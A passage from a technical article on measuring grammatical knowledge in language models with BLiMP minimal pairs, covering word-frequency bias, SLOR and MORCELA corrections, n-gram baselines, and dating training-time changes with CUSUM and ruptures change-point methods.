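More sentence pairs and more training runs reduce random error but don't remove bias in the sentences. If the ungrammatical sentences in a paradigm contain more common words or describe more ordinary events than the grammatical ones, a model can have a negative gap even though it has learned the rule. The opposite bias can produce a positive gap in a model that has learned nothing about the rule.

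Because a sentence's probability is a product of its tokens' probabilities, a rare word can lower it as much as a grammatical error. In the invented example from the message-and-error account, one error made a sentence about 2,000 times less probable. If the grammatical sentence also contains a word 5,000 times less probable in its position than the word that replaces it in the ungrammatical sentence, the ungrammatical sentence is 2.5 times as probable as the grammatical one. With ten tokens in each sentence, the gap is −0.09.

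### *Saluted* and *irritating*

Manna and colleagues examine two BLiMP pairs in which this seems to happen. Using word counts from COCA, a large corpus of contemporary American English, they estimate the perplexity that a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one, would assign to each sentence.

| Grammatical sentence | Bigram perplexity | Ungrammatical sentence | Bigram perplexity | Log-perplexity gap |
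|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robert has saluted.* | 5,112.0 | *Robert has gone to.* | 83.8 | −4.11 |
| *Patrick is irritating to talk to.* | 1,351.2 | *Patrick is about to talk to.* | 96.1 | −2.64 |

The *saluted* pair comes from a paradigm about verbs that can do without an object. *Salute* can, but *go to* can't. However, *go* is a much commoner verb than *salute*, and *to* often follows *gone*, so the bigram perplexity of the ungrammatical version is 61 times lower. (The figures for this pair cover only the words from *has* onwards.)

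The *irritating* pair contrasts two kinds of predicate. *Irritating* is a "tough" predicate, named after examples such as *tough to please*. In *Patrick is irritating to talk to*, Patrick is the person one talks to, so the final *to* must have no object after it. *About* is a "raising" predicate. In *Patrick is about to talk to*, Patrick does the talking, so the final *to* still needs an object. But after *is*, *about* is 649 times as frequent as *irritating*. The next word, *to*, is roughly three times as likely after *irritating* as after *about*, which offsets only a little of this difference.

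Together, these two ratios favour the ungrammatical sentence by about 216 to one, or 5.4 in total log-probability. Averaged over the full sentence's seven tokens, the gap is about −0.77. To offset this advantage, a model would have to make the full stop at least 216 times less probable after *about to talk to* than after *irritating to talk to*.

Manna and colleagues regard the *saluted* pair as a flaw in the test. Its verbs without an object are rare ones such as *yawn* and *vaporize*, while its verbs that need one include common combinations such as *go to* and *look like*, and nothing about English requires this difference. They therefore set the paradigm aside as uninformative. But they regard the *irritating* pair as a real obstacle to learning. Raising predicates are more frequent because their meanings are very abstract and fit almost any situation, whereas tough predicates require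 someone capable of feeling or thinking.

### Does the distinction hold?

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that these frequencies depend on grammar. White and Arase rebuilt BLiMP's paradigms with common, rare and very rare words. They couldn't find enough suitable words in each frequency range for several paradigms on tough and raising predicates, so a test writer can't vary frequency freely in these constructions.

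But the general tendency doesn't determine the ratio for a particular pair. BLiMP also pairs *fun* with *unlikely*, and a test writer could pair *easy* with *apt*. Part of the 649-to-one ratio comes from the choice of *irritating* and *about*, which is as arbitrary as the choice of *saluted* and *gone to*.

Manna and colleagues also apply the distinction unevenly. They set aside five paradigms as poorly controlled, all from the 24 in which their model preferred the ungrammatical sentences early in training, and none from the 34 in which it preferred the grammatical sentences throughout. Yet some of those 34 also use different verbs in the two sentences, as in *Jeffrey's sons are insulted/smiled by Tina's supervisor*, and Manna and colleagues attribute the model's success on passives to word frequency. An arbitrary choice of verbs should make a correct preference as uninformative as an incorrect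 one.

The *saluted* pair may not be typical of its paradigm. Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, and it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 82% of the pairs about verbs without an object. Word sequences that short therefore usually favour the grammatical sentence. Unlike the bigram calculation, the 5-gram model has enough context to learn that sentences rarely end after *has gone to*. It also uses total log-probability, which the extra word in *gone to* lowers, whereas that word can raise an average per word.

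On tough predicates, the 5-gram model scored only 33%, as Manna and colleagues' account would predict. BLiMP also has a mirror image of this paradigm, in which the raising predicate is the grammatical choice:

| | *Julia wasn't fun/unlikely to talk to* | *Rachel was apt/exciting to talk to Alicia* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 33% | 77% | 55% |
| LSTM | 34% | 93% | 64% |
| Transformer-XL | 45% | 86% | 66% |
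| GPT-2 | 72% | 92% | 82% |
| Individual people | 75% | 81% | 78% |

A model that always preferred the raising predicate would score 0% in one paradigm and 100% in the other, for an average of 50%. The average is therefore a fairer measure of what a model has learned about these predicates, and GPT-2's average was slightly higher than the people's.

Structural differences in frequency, which come from the language itself, are also present in the training text, so it's worth studying how models overcome them. But they distort the gap in the same way as arbitrary differences, so a test has to control for both.

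### When both sentences contain rare words

A mismatch in frequency between the two sentences is a more serious problem than rarity itself. White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs for each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms in each of three frequency ranges. They changed the nouns, verbs and adjectives but left names and grammatical words alone. These are the averages for seven models without instruction tuning:

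| Words | Occurrences per million words | Linked word pairs not found in COCA | Accuracy | Total log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 to 320 | 17.7% | 77.5% | 2.70 |
| Rare | 0.25 to 1.6 | 71.3% | 76.9% | 2.67 |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.16 | 86.3% | 76.0% | 2.62 |

The average log-probability per word of the grammatical sentences was 2.58 lower with the least frequent vocabulary than with the most frequent, which makes each word about 13 times less probable on average. The difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair barely changed. When both sentences contain equally rare words, most of the effect of their rarity cancels out.

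This doesn't settle what happens when only one sentence contains a rare word. White and Arase limit the mismatch by drawing both sentences' words from the same frequency range, but two words in the common range can still differ in frequency by a factor of 100. That corresponds to a difference of 4.6 in log-probability, which is more than the average difference within a pair.

Rare words lowered accuracy where the answer depends on a particular verb. In one passive paradigm, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones. To choose *Splicers weren't readjusted* over *Splicers weren't flounced*, a model must have learned that *readjust* takes an object and *flounce* normally doesn't, though each verb may appear only a handful of times in its training data. But accuracy rose by 9 points on subject–verb agreement across a relative clause. White and Arase suggest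 this is because rare words form fewer misleading combinations with their neighbours.

Faulty or obscure test sentences explain some of the losses, but probably not all of them. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, including pairs from eight paradigms in which the models had got worse. In those eight, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% of pairs with very rare ones. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. When White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, the models' accuracy on the same items fell by 6.7 points. Keeping only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended reduced the fall to 4.2 points.

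### Odd and ambiguous sentences

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that implausibility might interact with the grammatical contrast even if both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. They cite evidence that implausible meanings may affect people's judgements even when they choose between two sentences.

Familiar word combinations seem to have a small effect on accuracy overall. White and Arase ranked the pairs within each paradigm and frequency range by how often their word combinations appeared in COCA. Accuracy was 75.8% in the lowest quarter and 78.0% in the highest. However, this ranking is only an indirect measure of how plausible the sentences are.

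The distortion can be much greater in particular paradigms. BLiMP labels *Each book is there disturbing Margaret* as grammatical and *There is each book disturbing Margaret* as ungrammatical. The two sentences contain the same words, so word frequency can't explain a preference between them. But Manna and colleagues point out that the grammatical sentences in this paradigm are very strange in meaning, while many of the ungrammatical ones are acceptable on another reading. GPT-2 chose the supposedly grammatical sentence in only 24% of pairs, while individual people chose it in 76%. GPT-2 scored 99% on a related paradigm with more natural sentences, such as *There aren't many/all lights darkening*, so it is hard to attribute the 24% to a failure to learn the rule.

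Verbs with several meanings cause a similar problem. *Boast* normally takes no object, so BLiMP labels *Rose wasn't boasting Mark* ungrammatical. But Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that *The spa boasts 10 pools* is fine. Manna and colleagues also found that some sentences labeled ungrammatical in the paradigm on dropped objects have acceptable readings. A model that has learned every use of these verbs may assign such sentences a fairly high probability.

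White and Arase's results suggest that sentence probability understates what models have learned about verbs. With common words, the models scored 66.6% on dropped objects when compared by probability, but 87.0% when prompted to judge whether each sentence was acceptable. On a paradigm contrasting verbs such as *break* and *appear*, they scored 73.3% by probability and 93.1% by prompting. The two sentences in a pair use different verbs, which probably explains some of the difference between methods, because an acceptability judgment depends less directly on how common a verb is.

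### Subtracting word frequency

A researcher can also adjust the score instead of the sentences. The best-known adjustment is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012. Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin tested it against human acceptability ratings in 2017.

SLOR compares a word's probability in context with its overall frequency. Let *q*(*w*) be the share of all tokens in a large corpus that are *w*. For each token, one subtracts the logarithm of this frequency from the log-probability that the model assigns in context. The result is positive if the context makes the token more likely than usual. Averaging over the sentence gives

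$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})-\log q(w_i)\right]$$

Hu and colleagues point out that this is the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the text before it, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. Writing *U*(*s*) for the sum of the log frequencies, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)-U(s)}{n}$$

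For a pair in which both sentences have *n* tokens, the difference in SLOR is

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(g)-\mathrm{SLOR}(u)=G-\frac{U(g)-U(u)}{n}$$

where *G* is the log-perplexity gap. Every token that appears in both sentences contributes equally to *U*(*g*) and *U*(*u*), so it cancels. If the only difference is that the grammatical sentence has *a* where the ungrammatical one has *b*, this leaves

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(g)-\mathrm{SLOR}(u)=G-\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

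In the earlier example, *The author laughs/laugh*, the gap was 0.77. If *laugh* is twice as common as *laughs* overall, the difference in SLOR is 0.77 + 0.23 = 1.00. SLOR does not change the gap for pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as *Which bikes is John fixing?* and *Which is John fixing bikes?*

The correction can also produce a right answer for the wrong reason. In the bigram calculation for *irritating* and *about*, the total difference was −5.4. If *about* is 500 times as common as *irritating* overall (an invented figure), SLOR adds 6.2, which raises the difference to +0.8. The bigram model would then pass the test, even though it can't connect either predicate to the end of the sentence.

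### How much to subtract

SLOR subtracts the whole frequency term for every model. Tjuatja and colleagues asked whether this is the right amount. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers:

$$\mathrm{MORCELA}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)-\beta\,U(s)+\gamma}{n}$$

β sets how much of the frequency term to subtract, and γ adjusts for length. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the score is SLOR. With both at 0, it is the average log-probability per token.

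To find the best values of β and γ, they used 1,450 sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* that American English speakers had rated for acceptability from 1 to 7. They fitted a regression that predicts the ratings from the model's log-probability, word frequencies and sentence length, and derived β and γ from its coefficients. To measure how well the score worked, they repeatedly fitted it on four-fifths of the sentences and tested it on the remaining fifth. The language models came from the Pythia and OPT families and had up to 30 billion parameters.

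For every model, MORCELA's scores correlated better with the ratings than SLOR's did. The largest gain was 0.17, for the Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. Tjuatja and colleagues report that this gain covered 46% of the difference between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between the ratings of two halves of the human raters. These figures imply that the correlation rose from about 0.49 to 0.66.

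The best value of β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR, which sets β to 1, subtracts too much for frequency. The best value was generally lower for larger models, so SLOR overcorrects more for them. Larger models need less correction because they are better at predicting rare words from context, such as the name of a chemical in an article about that chemical.

Most of the gain over SLOR, however, depended on correcting for length. Adjusting β alone brought little or no improvement, while adjusting γ alone brought the smallest Pythia models up to the full score's performance. In a pair with equal token counts, γ cancels, and the difference in MORCELA is

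$$G-\beta\,\frac{U(g)-U(u)}{n}$$

Setting β to 0 therefore gives the gap, and setting it to 1 gives the difference in SLOR. In the *irritating* example, which uses invented frequencies, the sign of the result changes when β is about 0.87, so the choice of β alone can decide whether the model passes.

Tjuatja and colleagues fitted β to ratings of single sentences, and the value that best predicts those ratings may not be the best for comparing the sentences in a pair. The best value also depends on the kind of text. In *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019) predicted ratings of sentences from English learners' essays and found that SLOR did worse than a version that corrects for frequency but not length.

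The best β probably changes during training as well. If an early checkpoint has learned only how common each word is, its probabilities match the overall frequencies, so SLOR is zero for every sentence and the gap consists entirely of differences in frequency. Later in training, the same correction would be too strong. A fixed β would therefore add its own trend to the results, and refitting β at each checkpoint would change the measure along with the model. Plotting both the gap and the difference in SLOR is safer. If they have the same sign, the direction of the preference is the same for every β between 0 and 1.

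### What an n-gram model can already do

These corrections remove only the effect of single words. Short phrases can also favour one sentence, and researchers can measure how strongly with an n-gram model. Warstadt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 3.1 billion tokens of news text. It scored 61.2% overall on BLiMP, so they concluded that local word statistics alone probably can't solve the benchmark.

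As an average, this is reasonable, but the scores for individual paradigms vary enormously:

| Pair | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tara thinks that she/herself sounded like Wayne.* | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| *David would cure what snake?* / *What would David cure snake?* | 96% | 77% | 91% |
| *Nina has learned who/that most men sound like.* | 18% | 56% | 77% |
| *Should Monica ever grin?* / *Monica should ever grin.* | 1% | 67% | 98% |

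A score of 1% is as far from guessing as a score of 99%. In the last pair, the 5-gram model almost always prefers the ungrammatical sentence because *should ever* is a much more familiar sequence than *Monica ever*. GPT-2 gets two-thirds of these pairs right, so it must be using something that the 5-gram model lacks. Its 96% on the *Tara* pairs is much weaker evidence that it has learned syntax, because the words *that herself* are enough to identify the error.

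Even small n-gram models can outperform small neural ones on some tests of grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on speech to and around children and compared it with BabyBERTa, a small masked model trained on the same text. The 5-gram model did better on 18 of BLiMP's 67 paradigms.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also wrote simple rules that refer only to word order or the presence of particular words. These rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP and solved 14 paradigms perfectly. For example, a model can pass all of BLiMP's subject–verb agreement tests by matching the verb to the leftmost noun. Success on a paradigm therefore needn't require knowledge of sentence structure. But the researchers wrote the rules while looking at the test sentences, whereas a language model would have to find such rules in ordinary text. The result doesn't show that models succeed by using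 these rules, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

As an alternative to BLiMP, they recommend sentences from linguistics publications that many speakers have rated. On 2,391 pairs of these sentences, a trigram model scored with SLOR did about as well as BabyBERTa and came close to a RoBERTa model trained on 10 million words. They also compared sets of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. With all scores on a common scale, human ratings within a set had an average standard deviation of 0.29, compared with at least 0.45 for every neural model. The choice of words affected the models' scores much more than it affected people's ratings.

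Hu and colleagues reply that loosely matched pairs can understate what a model has learned because the sentences in each pair convey different messages, and they name the study by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues as an example. This would also explain why the models' scores vary so much within a set, since its eight sentences use different words and so convey different messages. But it can't explain the trigram model's success, because mismatched messages would affect that model too.

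Human-written examples can also have doubtful labels. The recommended collection labels *Sarah accurately counted the change* unacceptable, but speakers rated it 1.21 standard deviations above the average, almost the same as the 1.23 for its acceptable partner, *Sarah counted the change accurately*.

### Controlling the comparison

The problem starts with the sentences, so the best remedy is to build better pairs. For agreement, each verb form should be grammatical in half of the pairs and ungrammatical in the other half. For verbs that differ in whether they take an object, researchers can choose verbs of similar frequency and should avoid comparing a single verb with a verb plus a preposition.

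Test sets should also vary details that aren't part of the rule, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Manna and colleagues' model preferred the ungrammatical sentences in a paradigm with pairs such as *Whose hat should Tonya wear?* and *Whose should Tonya wear hat?* The errors came from pairs with plural nouns, where the ungrammatical sentence ends in an ordinary phrase such as *wear hats*. The model strongly preferred the grammatical sentences when the nouns were singular, but in those pairs a phrase such as *wear hat* is a local clue to the error. Neither the singular nor the plural pairs alone show whether the model has learned the rule.

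When the grammar itself makes one word more common than another, a crossed design can separate the two effects. It puts both words in both contexts. Here are invented log-probabilities for the *irritating* pair:

| | *… to talk to.* | *… to talk to Alicia.* |
|---|---|---|
| *Patrick is irritating …* | −34 (grammatical) | −42 (ungrammatical) |
| *Patrick is about …* | −31 (ungrammatical) | −33 (grammatical) |

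In both columns, the model gives the sentence with *about* the higher probability. But the difference is only 3 when the sentence stops at *to*, where *irritating* is correct, and 9 when it continues with *Alicia*. Subtracting one comparison from the other gives

$$[-34-(-31)]-[-42-(-33)]=-3+9=6$$

The frequency of *about* affects both columns equally, so it cancels. The remaining difference is evidence that the model connects the predicate with the end of the sentence. A bigram model would give −5.4 for both comparisons, so the result would be exactly zero. Warstadt and colleagues recommend this kind of design for islands, varying both whether the sentence contains an island and whether a question word has moved out of it. The design doubles the number of sentences, and it can't remove a preference that applies to only one combination, such as a stock phrase.

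A researcher can also score only the critical part of the sentence. If the two sentences begin differently but share the word or punctuation mark that reveals the error, the researcher can compare its probability in the two contexts. For the *irritating* pair, this means comparing the probability of the full stop after *irritating to talk to* with its probability after *about to talk to*, so the frequencies of *irritating* and *about* no longer enter the score. The method helps less when the sentences begin identically and differ at the critical word, as in *The author laughs/laugh*, because the frequencies of *laughs* and *laugh* still affect the score.

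Partial scoring also excludes words after the error that could distort the comparison. *Are numerous* is far more common than *is numerous*, so a model could score *The cats are numerous* above *The cats is numerous* without having learned that *cats* requires *are*. In Warstadt and colleagues' tests, whole-sentence and partial scoring gave similar results overall but differed in some paradigms. Transformer-XL did much worse on agreement under whole-sentence scoring, apparently because the words after the verb often reversed which sentence scored higher. However, partial scoring needs a single word at which the error first becomes detectable, and many BLiMP paradigms have no such word.

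An n-gram baseline helps detect any remaining bias. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a set of minimal pairs in several languages for words such as *ever*, reports one for each language. Its average accuracy is 63.2%, but in Persian it is below chance, and the neural models have less trouble there. The most informative baseline uses the same training text and scoring method as the model under study. Researchers can then divide each paradigm's pairs by which sentence the n-gram model prefers and plot the gap for each group. Short word sequences may be enough to explain a gap that is positive only where the n-gram model prefers the grammatical sentence, but not one that is also positive where it prefers the ungrammatical sentence.

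## How is the gap tracked during training?

Researchers track the gap by saving checkpoints during training, scoring the same sentence pairs with each one, and plotting the result for each paradigm. Models change fastest at the start, so the early checkpoints should be closest together. Saving the model before its first training step also helps, because any gap at that point comes from the random starting values or the scoring method, not from learning.

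The gap is easier to interpret when plotted with the two log perplexities it is calculated from, because it can widen either when grammatical sentences become easier to predict or when ungrammatical ones become harder. Studies are also easier to compare if the horizontal axis counts tokens. Many papers instead count training steps (updates to the model's weights), but the amount of text per step varies between studies.

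### One model, 67 curves

Manna and colleagues followed all of BLiMP in this way. They trained a 12-layer version of Meta's OPT from scratch on BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection meant to be closer to a child's experience of language than the huge collections used to train commercial models. Each step used up to 32,768 tokens. They saved checkpoints from step 100 to step 30,800, often at first and then less often, because storing the model at every step would have taken too much space.

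For each paradigm, they averaged the gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%, ignored the middle, and classified the curve by the two signs. Here a positive gap means a preference for the grammatical sentences, the reverse of the paper's own convention:

| Pattern | Mean gap, first 30% of checkpoints | Mean gap, last 30% | Paradigms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | Positive | Positive | 34 |
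| Wrong throughout | Negative | Negative | 24 |
| Corrected late | Negative | Positive | 9 |
| Turned wrong late | Positive | Negative | 0 |

(One passage of the paper gives 33 for the first group, but the groups add up to 67 only with 34.)

The model had the wrong preference throughout training in five of the eight island paradigms. The paradigms it corrected late included both on anaphor agreement and both on ellipsis. One paradigm in the second group, on agreement with irregular plurals, doesn't quite fit the group's label, because the model preferred the grammatical sentences during the last five checkpoints. Judged by those checkpoints, the model ended with the right preference in 44 paradigms and the wrong one in 23, so it had corrected ten of the 33 paradigms that started out wrong.

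The study's clearest result is that the fourth group is empty. The model never lost a preference that had been correct on average early on, and this finding doesn't depend on any method for dating changes. The labels ignore the size of the gap, though. Manna and colleagues judged that the two kinds of sentence had barely separated in five of the paradigms that were wrong throughout and four of those that were correct throughout, so these nine might have landed in other groups with a slightly different model. The sign of each gap also comes from summed perplexities, which a few extreme sentences can dominate. Because the early checkpoints were closer together, the first 30% of checkpoints cover much less than 30% of training.

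### Dating the shift with CUSUM

The classification says whether a preference changed between the beginning and the end, but not when. To find the date, Manna and colleagues used two methods of change-point detection. The first is a form of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It splits the series after each checkpoint in turn and compares the average gap on either side. With *G*ᵢ for a paradigm's gap at the *i*th of *T* checkpoints, the statistic for a split after checkpoint *t* is

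$$C_t=\left|\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}G_i-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}G_i\right|$$

The change point is the checkpoint where splitting the sequence gives the largest difference between the average gap before and after the split. Suppose a paradigm has gaps of −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 at six checkpoints. Splitting after the third gives an average of −0.07 before and 0.57 after, a difference of 0.63. Every other split gives a smaller difference, so the method correctly places the change between the third and fourth checkpoints.

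The results are harder to interpret when the gap changes gradually. The table compares this series with three others, all invented:

| Curve | Gaps at the six checkpoints | Split after 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.53 | **0.63** | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Steady | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
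| Speeding up | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | **0.80** |
| Slowing down | 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | **0.80** | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the gap rises by equal amounts, every split gives the same difference, so even tiny random fluctuations can determine the date. If the rise speeds up, the change point falls at the last possible split, and if it slows down, at the first. These dates reflect the shape of the whole curve rather than a particular change in the model at that point.

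Unevenly spaced checkpoints make this worse, because CUSUM treats them as evenly spaced. Suppose the gap grows steadily by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, and a researcher saves checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 steps. The gap doubles from each checkpoint to the next, so its growth appears to speed up, and CUSUM puts the change at step 16,000, as late as it can.

The standard version of CUSUM is less drawn to the ends. Horváth, Miller and Rice (2019), in *A New Class of Change Point Test Statistics of Rényi Type*, show that it amounts to multiplying the difference between the two averages by

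$$\frac{t(T-t)}{T^{3/2}}$$

which is largest for a split in the middle. They study the version without this weight because it is better at detecting real changes near the beginning or end of a series. But an average of only a few checkpoints is also noisier. With 40 checkpoints and independent noise, the difference between the averages varies 2.3 times as much for a split after the second checkpoint as for one in the middle.

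Horváth and colleagues exclude splits too close to the ends and accept a change only if the largest difference exceeds a threshold that chance would rarely reach. Manna and colleagues also exclude some checkpoints at the ends, but they describe no threshold. They say their methods find the point where the separation "became statistically significant", but their CUSUM procedure returns a change point for any series, even one that is pure noise.

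### Dating the shift with ruptures

The second method comes from a Python library. Truong, Vayatis and Oudre (2018), in *ruptures*, describe change-point detection as a search for the best way to cut a series into segments. Each segment has a cost, which is low if its values fit together well, and the aim is to minimise

$$\sum_{k}c(\text{segment}_k)+\text{penalty}$$

The penalty makes extra cuts expensive. Without one, the cheapest solution would usually be to cut the series into tiny pieces.

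A simple way to score a segment is to sum the squared deviations from its average. For the sudden curve in the table, cutting the series after the third checkpoint reduces the total from 0.615 to 0.013, so the cut is worth making if its penalty is below 0.602. Unlike CUSUM without a threshold, this method can return no change point.

With this cost, the saving from a cut is related to the CUSUM statistic:

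$$\text{saving}=\frac{t(T-t)}{T}\,C_t^2$$

The first factor again gives more weight to cuts near the middle. For the curve that speeds up, cutting after the fourth checkpoint gives the largest saving, whereas CUSUM puts the cut after the fifth. The two methods can therefore disagree about a gradual change even without noise.

Manna and colleagues used a more flexible criterion based on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values are. Truong and colleagues explain that this approach maps the series into a high-dimensional space and looks for shifts in the average there, so it can also detect changes in the spread of the values. With the kernel in the OPT study, similarity falls towards zero as two values move apart, so the difference between a large gap and a very large one has little effect. Growth late in training therefore has less influence than it does in CUSUM.

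Finding the best set of cuts can take a lot of computing, so they approximated it with binary segmentation. The code in ruptures' *Binary segmentation* tries a range of cuts, makes the one that most improves the fit, and repeats this within the resulting segments until a stopping rule applies. By default, the program tries only every fifth position, so the change points can only be multiples of five, according to the ruptures user guide. It returns the change points in order of position, so the first one in the list is the earliest change, which isn't necessarily the largest.

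### What the dates show

Manna and colleagues report the average change point for each group. The medians below follow from the dates they list for individual paradigms:

| Group | CUSUM, mean | CUSUM, median | ruptures, mean | ruptures, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout (34) | 7,351 | 1,250 | 6,234 | 6,850 |
| Wrong throughout (24) | 5,542 | 1,250 | 6,798 | 6,850 |
| Corrected late (9) | 20,367 | 20,000 | 6,994 | 6,850 |

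The average CUSUM dates differed between groups by more than the variation within groups would lead one to expect (analysis of variance, *F*(2, 64) = 8.25, *p* = 0.0006). A test based on ranks also showed a difference (*p* = 0.0026). The dates were later for the late corrections than for the paradigms that were correct throughout (*p* = 0.0011) or wrong throughout (*p* = 0.0004). Those last two groups didn't differ reliably from each other (*p* = 0.48).

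The third group's curves change late partly because of how the group is defined. A curve belongs to this group if it is negative on average at the start and positive at the end, so it has to rise substantially after the early checkpoints. Curves in the other two groups can settle near their final values almost immediately. Finding later changes in the third group therefore mostly confirms how the researchers sorted the curves.

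Of the eight determiner–noun agreement paradigms, for example, five were correct throughout and three were corrected late. CUSUM nevertheless dates seven of them to step 20,000 and the other to step 28,000. All eight gaps probably kept growing until late in training, and whether a paradigm counted as early or late depended on whether its gap started above or below zero. The eight paradigms also test closely related rules with similar sentences, but the significance tests treat them as independent.

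The comparison between correct and wrong preferences is more informative, because neither label determines when the change should happen. The identical medians suggest that wrong preferences form about as early as correct ones. The large *p*-value alone wouldn't show this, because the changes in each group range from step 350 to step 28,000 or later, which would make a moderate difference hard to detect.

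The dates from ruptures don't reproduce the late group's delay, and the two methods give different dates for every paradigm. Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the groups more clearly. But clearer separation doesn't make the dates more accurate, especially when the definition of the groups favours one method.

### Was there a formative period?

Manna and colleagues conclude that the model went through a critical phase of structure formation that culminated around steps 5,000 to 7,000 and fixed many correct preferences along with some wrong ones. The averages seem to fit, since four of the six lie in that range and a fifth is just above it. The dates for individual paradigms don't:

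| Change point | CUSUM | ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 5,000 | 42 | 29 |
| Steps 5,000 to 7,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Steps 7,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 18 |
| After step 10,000 | 22 | 0 |

CUSUM places only two of the 67 changes in the supposed critical phase. Most of its dates are very early, with 18 at step 350, while 19 are at step 20,000 or later. The average date for the paradigms that were correct throughout, step 7,351, falls between these extremes, when hardly any changes occurred. An unweighted difference of averages applied to smooth curves would also be expected to produce clusters near both ends.

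The ruptures dates look more supportive, but the agreement between the groups may come from the program's settings. The dates take only five values: 3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750. By default, the program tests only every fifth checkpoint. If the researchers kept that default and trimmed both ends of the series, few other dates may have been possible. Picking among these five at random would give an average of 6,630, which is close to all three group averages.

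The four patterns support only the weaker claim that most preferences had their final sign early in training. A more direct test for a critical phase would measure how fast the gap changes per million tokens and check whether that change speeds up in many paradigms at the same time.

The appendix gives one training configuration and one random seed. It describes repeating the training with different intervals between checkpoints, but these runs aren't independent because they share a seed. They can't show whether a different seed would produce the same 24 wrong preferences, or produce them at the same point in training.

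The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 30,800, because the schedule raised it over the first 32,000 steps. If the rise was linear, as it usually is, steps 5,000 to 7,000 took place at 16–22% of the highest rate. The persistence of the wrong preferences is therefore a little more striking, because later steps were larger and could more easily have reversed them. But a faster rise would probably have moved the changes to earlier steps.

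The model was also far from fully trained. It was set to train for 20 passes over the text, which would take at least 61,000 steps, so the last checkpoint is about halfway through at best. Its accuracy on BLiMP, averaged over the final three checkpoints, was lower than that of every model in the original benchmark study, including the 5-gram model (61.2%). Manna and colleagues argue that the results are still relevant to stronger models, because paradigms that were easier for their model tended to be easier for the others and for people. But the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.52, and even the highest accounts for only about 27% of the variation between paradigms, so many of the preferences that were wrong at step 30,800 might be right in a better model.

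### Perplexity on altered languages

Other studies have tracked different quantities across checkpoints. The simplest is perplexity on held-out text. Researchers can learn little about grammar from it when the text is ordinary English, but more when they change the language itself. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, did this to test a claim by Chomsky and others that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They altered the BabyLM text with changes such as shuffling the words of each sentence, reversing part of it, or moving a verb's ending four words to the right. They trained separate copies of GPT-2 on each version, using five random seeds.

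The models' perplexities differed clearly after about 500 training steps. Models trained on unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout the comparison with shuffled text, and those trained on randomly shuffled sentences had the highest. Each perplexity was a geometric mean over 10,000 test sentences, so a few very improbable sentences couldn't dominate it.

This comparison is between different models, each tested on its own language, so it doesn't show whether any one model assigns lower perplexity to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. Part of the difference would also remain even if the models learned perfectly, because a random word order is harder to predict.

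Kallini and colleagues call perplexity a coarse measure, and their second experiment comes closer to measuring the gap. In one version of the language, a separate token after each verb replaces its ending, so *cleans* becomes *clean* plus a marker for the singular. Where the marker belongs, they compared its probability with that of the word that would come next if the marker were missing. The context is the same for both, so the comparison isolates the rule about where the marker goes.

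Throughout training, the difference was largest when the marker came directly after the verb. Models also learned to predict it four tokens or four words later, but less strongly. The repeated runs provide error bars at each checkpoint, which the OPT study lacks.

They also looked inside the models for the information behind these predictions. They ran a sentence with a singular subject, replaced some of the model's internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject, and checked whether the model then predicted the plural marker. When the marker was next to the verb, this worked nearly every time from about training step 1,500, earlier than in the other languages. This result shows where in the model the information about the subject affects the prediction, which a change in the gap does not.

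### Valid and invalid strings in an invented language

It is often unclear whether a test using English sentences isolates grammar. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, avoided this problem by inventing a language. Its grammar determines the order of parts of speech, and separate "type constraints" determine which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small transformer on new strings at every step, with a constant learning rate and three random seeds.

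During training, they recorded the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for more probable strings, of four kinds of string:

| Kind of string | Follows the grammar | Follows the type constraints |
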